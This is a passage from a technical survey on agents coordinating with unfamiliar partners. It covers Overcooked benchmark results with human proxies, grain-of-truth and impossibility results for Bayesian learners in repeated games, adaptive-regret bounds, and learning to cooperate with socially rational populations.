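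### Tests with imitated and real people

People are harder to study than programs, so many researchers test agents with human proxies, which are policies trained to imitate recorded human play. *ROTATE* includes such a test, with proxies trained on the recordings that Carroll and colleagues published. A score of 1 means that the agent and the proxy earned as much together as two copies of the proxy:

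| | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

ROTATE was the most consistent, averaging 0.74. But neither these methods nor the other four reached an average of 1 in any kitchen, so the proxies did better with copies of themselves than with any of the trained agents.

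Fictitious Co-Play had the lowest average of all seven methods, 0.50, although it had been one of the stronger methods with the AI test partners. It did especially well with partners trained by the same basic algorithm as its own training partners. Its good results with AI partners are therefore weak evidence of how it would do with people, and the same doubt applies to any method whose test partners resemble its training partners. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports results with human participants as well as with "novel" AI partners, but the novel partners came from a second run of the procedure that had produced the training partners.

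A generative model of partners can supply more variety than a stored list. Like the network behind the Boltzmann policy distribution, it can produce endless new policies, but these resemble the partners it learned from. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines such a model with a search for partners that the agent handles badly. Its trial recruited 40 people online to play in two of the most complex kitchens, one of which lets partners choose between two dishes. Each person played six rounds, each with a different agent, in random order. This design allows a fair comparison of agents. However, because each pairing lasted only one round, it mainly measures how well an agent copes at first and does not test whether it would adapt to a particular person over many rounds.

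Another way to prepare an agent to work with people is to vary the task instead of the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* uses programs that can create billions of solvable coordination tasks. When paired with real people, agents trained on such tasks scored higher than competitive alternatives, and people judged them more favourably. The proposed explanation is that agents trained to cooperate in many layouts learn general norms, such as keeping out of the way, because conventions that depend on one layout don't help in the next. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this approach with varied partners.

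### More partners, more variety or human data

The number of partners in a set is a poor guide to how well it prepares an agent. In the foraging game, ROTATE's generated partners earned an average of 0.499 out of a possible 0.5 with their own best responses, and 0.427 with the best responses to the other partners. (These averages leave out two of the 30 partners, which had learned to do nothing.) A response learned for one partner therefore earned about 86% as much with the others. Adding partners that call for nearly the same response teaches an agent little, just as adding partners that play B does in the A/B game.

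There is better evidence that training with a variety of partners helps. Without the store of earlier partners, ROTATE did worse on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because the agent forgot old conventions as it learned new ones. A new agent trained on the finished store matched the original on three tasks and did worse on the other three. So much of the benefit came from the partners themselves, and some came from meeting them in an order based on the agent's weaknesses.

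The value of human data is harder to judge, because none of these comparisons is between agents that differ only in whether they were trained on it. ROTATE's scores with the proxies show that an agent trained only with artificial partners can do fairly well with models that imitate people. The Boltzmann policy distribution also did well in Overcooked without human data. But results with real people suggest that variety in the tasks matters too, so a designer with limited resources should not devote them all to partners.

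Most of the test partners in these studies are poor stand-ins for boundedly rational people. The AI partners for ROTATE had to be competent, and the hand-written ones follow fixed rules, such as collecting food in a set order. A half-trained agent from Fictitious Co-Play makes many mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to match the mistakes caused by limited memory or foresight. Human proxies are better stand-ins, and *JaxAHT* adds one for foraging based on 1,299 games played by 180 people.

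Even proxies may leave out what makes individuals predictable. The Overcooked recordings contain only about 16 games per kitchen, according to Jing and colleagues. A proxy that imitates everyone's pooled play from the current state alone can follow one player's route at one moment and another's the next, whereas a real person tends to keep to the same route. An agent would gain little from trying to learn such a proxy's habits, so these tests probably undervalue adaptation. The proxies also don't improve with practice, unlike the participants in *CooT* (2025), who had one warm-up trial before their scores counted.

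## Partners who learn and adapt in turn

A person who works with an agent for several rounds usually learns about the agent while the agent learns about them. To include such a partner in its hypothesis set, the agent needs policies that depend on the partner's beliefs about the agent, and those beliefs may include what the partner thinks the agent believes about them. In theory, a set can contain partners who reason like this, but a real agent could not use the known construction. Learning without models does not solve the problem in general either, because the agent's experiments can change the partner it is trying to learn about.

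### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with private beliefs about the other players' strategies. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that two such players eventually predict future play accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some probability to the other's actual strategy.

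A grain of truth on both sides means that realizability holds for both players at once. Accurate predictions alone, as in Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, require only the learner to be Bayesian, while the equilibrium result requires every player to choose best responses. Even then, the equilibrium may be a poor one for the team, such as both players always playing A in the A/B game.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the players' best responses. Every policy in the set cooperates until a chosen round (which may never come) or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these policies, its best response has the same form: cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever. Two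 such players therefore have each other's policies in their hypothesis sets, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Adding just one more policy, tit-for-tat, breaks this. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who thinks its partner may be following it can have reason to cooperate again after a run of defections, to see whether cooperation returns. No policy in the enlarged set defects first and later tries cooperating in this way, so the player's best response is no longer in the set.

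### Why a rational partner tends to fall outside the set

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, describe the difficulty as circular. The learner's prior must give some weight to the partner's true beliefs about the learner. But those beliefs are accurate only if they account for the learner's prior, so neither player can fully specify its prior before the other has.

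In papers of 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar proved that for a wide range of games no set of policies can escape this circle while meeting a few natural conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the conditions as follows:

- The players learn to predict each other's actions.
- Simple changes to a policy, such as renaming its actions, give another policy in the set.
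- For every policy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some minimum probability.
- The set always contains a nearly best response for each player.

The result covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who knows the other's move can secure a higher payoff than a player who must choose without knowing it. The A/B game is an example. Suppose the learner's policy is deterministic and belongs to the set. Swapping A and B turns it into another policy in the set, and a partner who follows that policy plays the opposite of the learner in every round, so the learner earns nothing. If the learner could predict this partner, it would match every move and earn at least 1 point a round. The learner therefore cannot predict every policy in the set and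 also have its own best-response policy in the set.

The argument requires only that the set of possible partners be symmetric between the two actions. It holds even if the agent never meets a partner like this one, and no sensible teammate would behave this way. A designer can avoid this conclusion by excluding perverse partners, but that requires deciding in advance what a sensible partner looks like.

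Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a different argument in 2001, using matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. In the basic game's only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random. A rational player is willing to randomise only if both options seem exactly equally good. Adding a tiny random amount to the payoffs makes the chance of an exact tie zero, so rational players won't randomise. But a player who can predict the other's deterministic choices will exploit them. The players must therefore fail either to predict each other or to act rationally on their predictions. This is less of a problem for teams, because a team usually has an equilibrium without randomness, such as always playing B in the A/B game.

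### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set that does contain the best responses to itself. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs. Given a program that may toss coins and a number $p$, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above or below $p$. That program may itself query the oracle.

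This can lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold $p$, which is one half here. It gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle has made no mistake.

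Two players who share such an oracle can predict each other without endless mutual simulation. The set of policies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help includes every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. Bayesian players who use this set as their hypotheses therefore give each other's true policies a positive probability, a condition known as having a grain of truth.

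Wyeth and colleagues explain how this fits with the negative results. The set breaks Nachbar's condition on deterministic policies. It contains a randomising policy that works through a list of all programs, one per round, and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for each. Every deterministic policy that a program can carry out must therefore differ from the randomising policy in the round when its program comes up. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set is countable, so it cannot cover arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

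Wyeth and colleagues also repair the earlier paper, which in their view did not fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that Bayesian players with these beliefs approach equilibrium in any computable repeated game known to the players, including games with more than two actions. Their results extend to games that never repeat and that the players do not know at the start.

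In an unknown game, a grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian players to play well. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each could win every round by changing strategy, but neither tries because each is almost certain that any change would earn them nothing from then on. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights, follows the best response to it for a while, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to correct such beliefs.

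None of this gives a designer an algorithm, because the oracle is only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right ones, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth and colleagues add that all players must use the same oracle, an assumption they find hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, but strangers have little reason to resolve every tie in the same way.

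### Regret when the partner reacts

A learner could give up on modelling its partner and try to earn as much as some simple policy would have earned. External regret is the wrong measure for this if the partner reacts to the learner's moves. Suppose the partner in the A/B game copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always plays A earns 1 point a round and has no external regret, because A was the best reply each time the partner played A. But if the learner had always played B, the partner would have played B too, and they would have earned 2 points a round.

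Adaptive regret counts this loss. Let $\bar V(\mu,\pi)$ be the average payoff per round when the learner uses policy $\mu$ and the partner uses $\pi$ in a game that never ends, and let $\Phi$ be the benchmark class. Then, in the definition of Loftin and Oliehoek,

$$\mathrm{AdReg}(\mu,\pi)=\max_{e\in\Phi}\bar V(e,\pi)-\bar V(\mu,\pi).$$

The definition allows for a partner that responds differently to $e$ than to $\mu$. With the copying partner, the learner's adaptive regret is 1. Policy regret applies the same idea to a fixed number of rounds.

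No learner can keep adaptive regret at zero with every partner, as the following game from Loftin and Oliehoek shows (the action names are added here):

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right | Partner plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays Left** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays Right** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays Left until the learner plays Right, then switches to Safe forever. Another starts with Right and switches to Safe forever if the learner ever plays Left. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. With each partner, some fixed policy earns 2 points a round, but the learner's first move determines which partner it can do well with. If it opens with Left with probability $q$ and stays with its choice, it earns an average of $1+q$ points a round with the first partner and $2-q$ with the second. The best average it can guarantee is $3/2$, by tossing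 a fair coin to choose its first move.

Realizability does not help here. A learner whose hypothesis set contains exactly these two partners will know which one it has after a single round, but by then it is too late. Loftin and Oliehoek think it reasonable to imagine someone falling back on a safe routine when a new partner behaves unexpectedly, so permanent punishment may be a less odd way to treat a teammate than it seems.

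### Partners who forgive, but slowly

Some earlier algorithms have guarantees against adaptive partners, provided the partner is what Loftin and Oliehoek call flexible. A partner is flexible if, whenever the learner repeats one action for $s$ rounds, the learner's average payoff comes within about $c\,s^{-r}$ of that action's long-run payoff. The same constants $c$ and $r$, with $r > 1/4$, must apply whatever happened before those rounds. The learner can then test each action for long enough and keep the best.

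The flexibility assumption excludes partners who use fictitious play, one of the simplest learning rules. Such a partner plays a best response to the frequencies of the learner's past actions. Suppose both players in the A/B game have played A for 1,000 rounds, and the learner now tries B. The partner prefers A as long as more than two thirds of the learner's moves have been A, so it keeps playing A until the learner has played B about 500 times. The learner earns nothing during those rounds, although always playing B earns 2 points a round in the long run. After 10,000 rounds of A, the wait would be about 5,000 rounds, so no fixed length of trial is long enough for every history.

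Loftin and Oliehoek therefore try the weaker assumption that the partner is open-ended, meaning that committing forever to a given fixed benchmark policy earns the same long-run average payoff whatever happened before. An agent can eventually recover from any mistake with such a partner, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Fictitious play is open-ended in any fully cooperative game if these benchmark policies are fixed actions.

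Even this much forgiveness is not enough. For any $N\ge 3$ there is a game with $N$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 such that, for every learning algorithm, some open-ended partner forces

$$\mathrm{AdReg}\;\ge\;\frac12\Bigl[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\Bigr]^2,$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number as small as one likes. With ten actions the bound approaches 0.32, and with very many actions it approaches one half. With three it is only about 0.06.

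In the game used in the proof, the pair earns 1 for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise. If the partner always picks at random among the $N$ actions, a learning algorithm earns $1/N$ on average whatever it does. The algorithm may eventually settle on one action, or it may keep switching forever.

If a learning algorithm eventually settles on one action, a partner can be designed to defeat it. By some round the algorithm has almost certainly settled, and there is some action, say number 7, on which it settles with a probability of at most $1/N$. The partner plays at random until that round. From then on it plays 7 whenever the learner has just played 7, and otherwise continues at random. Always playing 7 would have earned 1 point a round, but a learner that has settled on another action encounters only random play, so it gets no evidence that 7 is better. With ten actions, the algorithm's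 regret is at least $0.8 - \delta$.

If the learner never stops switching actions, the partner responds to each new action by calculating how long the learner is likely to keep it, playing at random for that long, and only then starting to match. The learner would have earned 1 in the long run by sticking with any action, but it nearly always switches too soon. With ten actions, its regret approaches 0.9.

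An algorithm can also settle with some probability and otherwise keep switching forever. The partner then uses whichever of the two tricks hurts the learner more. With ten actions, the resulting bound is lowest when the chance of switching forever is about 44%. That minimum is 0.36, slightly above the value from the simpler formula.

This partner has to know the learner's algorithm and predict when it will give up, so it is a poor model of a person. Loftin and Oliehoek also point out that if the learner might or might not settle, there may be no program that can carry out the partner's strategy. It is not known whether some computable learner can avoid adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner. However, a program could defeat the earlier algorithms they discuss, which never stop exploring. The theorem is best read as a reason to make further assumptions about the partner, not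 as a forecast of how learners will do with people.

### Short memories and consistent responses

The simplest further assumption is that the partner's play depends only on the last $k$ rounds. Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham studied learning against opponents with this kind of bounded memory in 2005. Once the learner has repeated an action for $k$ rounds, its earlier actions can no longer affect the opponent's play, so the learner knows how long a trial has to last.

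The effect can be large. If the partner who has seen 1,000 A's counts only the learner's last ten moves, like the partner in Melo and Sardinha's model, four B's bring the share of A's down to 60%, below two thirds, and the partner switches to B. With a memory of 100 moves, the switch takes 34 B's, and with unlimited memory it takes about 500.

Loftin and Oliehoek consider it too restrictive to assume that a partner uses only part of the history, because many natural learning rules use all of it. A learner that uses the whole history would itself fall outside the class of partners it can handle, so its guarantee may not apply when two such learners are paired.

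*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that in longer tasks, a partner's short memory is not enough to make learning efficient. The paper considers games with states, where the partner chooses its policy for each episode by applying a rule to the learner's recent policies, including the current one. If the partner remembers everything, the learner's policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. If the partner's memory is short but its rule can change between episodes, the learner may need exponentially more episodes as episodes get longer.

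Suppose the rule never changes and the partner responds only to the learner's current policy. The learner may still have to try nearly every policy it has, because the partner can respond in completely different ways to two nearly identical policies. In the earlier example with ten states, ten steps and two actions, that means up to $2^{100}$ policies. Seeing the partner's policy after each episode, as in the algorithm of Liu, Wang and Jin, doesn't help, because the learner needs to know how the partner would have responded to a different policy.

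Nguyen-Tang and Arora restore learning with an assumption they call consistency, which means that if two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the partner's responses to them also agree there. In the same example, the learner then has to estimate only $10\times10\times2=200$ response distributions, and its policy regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. If the partner remembers several episodes, the learner must also change policy rarely, because the partner takes time to adjust after each change.

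Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a partner who pursues its own interests has good reason to respond consistently, but consistency is still a strong assumption about people. A cook who sees a new colleague drop plates at the sink may stop relying on that colleague at the stove. The assumption rules this out, because it lets behaviour at the sink affect responses only at the sink. Small departures from the assumption add limited regret, on the order of $\zeta T$ if the partner's log-probabilities vary by up to $\zeta$ where they should agree.

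The method also assumes realizability, since the partner's action probabilities in every state must belong to a family that the learner knows. It must also search through all of the learner's policies, so the $2^{100}$ policies are again a problem, this time because of the computing time they require.

### Populations that already cooperate

People already cooperate with one another, and a learner may be able to take advantage of this. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, call a population socially intelligent if its members are individually rational and mutually compatible. Members are individually rational if each has low external regret whatever its partner does. They are mutually compatible if, when two of them play together, they do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both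 players.

Individual rationality does not ensure compatibility. Two players who always play A in the A/B game have no external regret, but they are not compatible, because both would earn more if they always played B. A population can have both properties if its members follow a shared convention for each game while their own regret stays low, and switch to exponential weights when their regret passes a limit.

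An outsider does not know the convention. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* that the members could begin every game with a secret code and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong, so a learner with no prior information cannot fit in with every such population. They therefore give the learner recordings of members playing with one another, which include each player's payoffs, although these are private during play. The learner aims for low altruistic regret, which measures how much less the partner earns than it would in whichever of these good equilibria is worst for the partner.

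Neither property is enough on its own. If the members are individually rational but not compatible, the recordings may contain only poor outcomes, and the learner cannot learn a better one even from unlimited data. If they are compatible but not individually rational, they may punish one wrong move forever, so the learner has to copy them perfectly. For example, if members use the first ten rounds as a handshake to tell each other their payoffs, with two actions each, there are $4^{10}$ (about a million) possible openings, and the learner needs recordings of a large share of them.

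With both properties, the learner can use a method called imitate-then-commit:

1. From the recordings, estimate what a member with the learner's payoffs would do after each short history.
2. Copy that behaviour for the first $m$ rounds and record how often each pair of actions occurs.
3. From those frequencies, calculate a fixed way of playing to which the partner's best response would, on average, earn the partner at least as much as it has earned so far. (This may involve drawing one of several policies at random.)
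4. Play that way for the rest of the game, without reacting to the partner.

The first $m$ rounds should go well because the members are compatible and the learner behaves like one of them. After that, the learner plays a fixed policy and no longer needs to know how members behave. The partner is individually rational, so it must do almost as well as its best response to that policy. It either carries on as before or switches to something better for itself. In the A/B game, suppose the opening rounds lead both players to B, and the learner then plays B forever. The partner loses 2 points each time it plays A, so if its regret averages at most 0.02 points a round, it can play A in at most 1% of rounds.

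The saving comes from the short period of imitation. With $N$ actions, $G$ possible sets of payoffs and $K$ recorded games, the error from copying $m$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{N^{2(m+1)}\,G\,m^2\ln K}{K}.$$

With two actions and two sets of payoffs, this bound gives about 36 million recordings to copy five rounds with an error of at most 0.1, and about $10^{68}$ to copy a whole game of 100 rounds. The bound still grows exponentially with $m$, so the method is practical only if members reach a good arrangement within a few rounds. Even five rounds would take far more recordings than anyone has of people working together.

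When the players share a payoff and the learner knows it, as in the A/B game, the learner can skip the recordings. It can play B from the start and let the partner follow.

### Limits that help and errors that hurt

A partner's limits can make the learner's task easier. A partner with a short memory cannot punish the learner forever for a past action, and one with little computing power cannot predict when the learner will lose patience. Limited reasoning also keeps the two from forming beliefs about each other's beliefs without end. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest a version of the cognitive hierarchy in which the lowest level ignores what the learner does, the next adapts to partners of that kind, and so on up to some maximum, so that a learner would have to consider only finitely many levels.

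Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest assuming that a partner adapts only when it expects to gain from the extra complexity. A partner that is certain the learner will play Left has no reason to use a grim trigger, because always playing Left is simpler and gets the same reward. But if it thinks Left and Right are equally likely, it has good reason to adapt. They have not proved a guarantee for a learner under either assumption.

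Several of these guarantees rely on the partner pursuing its own payoff, so they may not hold when the partner makes errors in choosing actions. The careless partner described earlier plays B only 69% of the time even when it is certain that the learner will play B. Its external regret is then about 0.62 points a round, which is far too high for imitate-then-commit. Loftin and colleagues themselves doubt that most real agents, including people, use learning rules with low external regret. Their weaker standard requires a partner to do about as well as fictitious play would have done, but the careless partner fails that too once the learner has settled on B.

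A partner's habits can do the learner more harm than its slips. If the partner repeats A, A, A, B, B whatever the learner does, a learner that commits to B will not change that pattern and will miss what it could gain by following the cycle. A learner that commits should therefore check whether the partner is adapting. If the partner remembers only the last ten moves and responds to them, ten rounds of B are enough to find out. But if the partner may remember every move, no fixed number of rounds is enough to tell whether it is adapting slowly or not at all.
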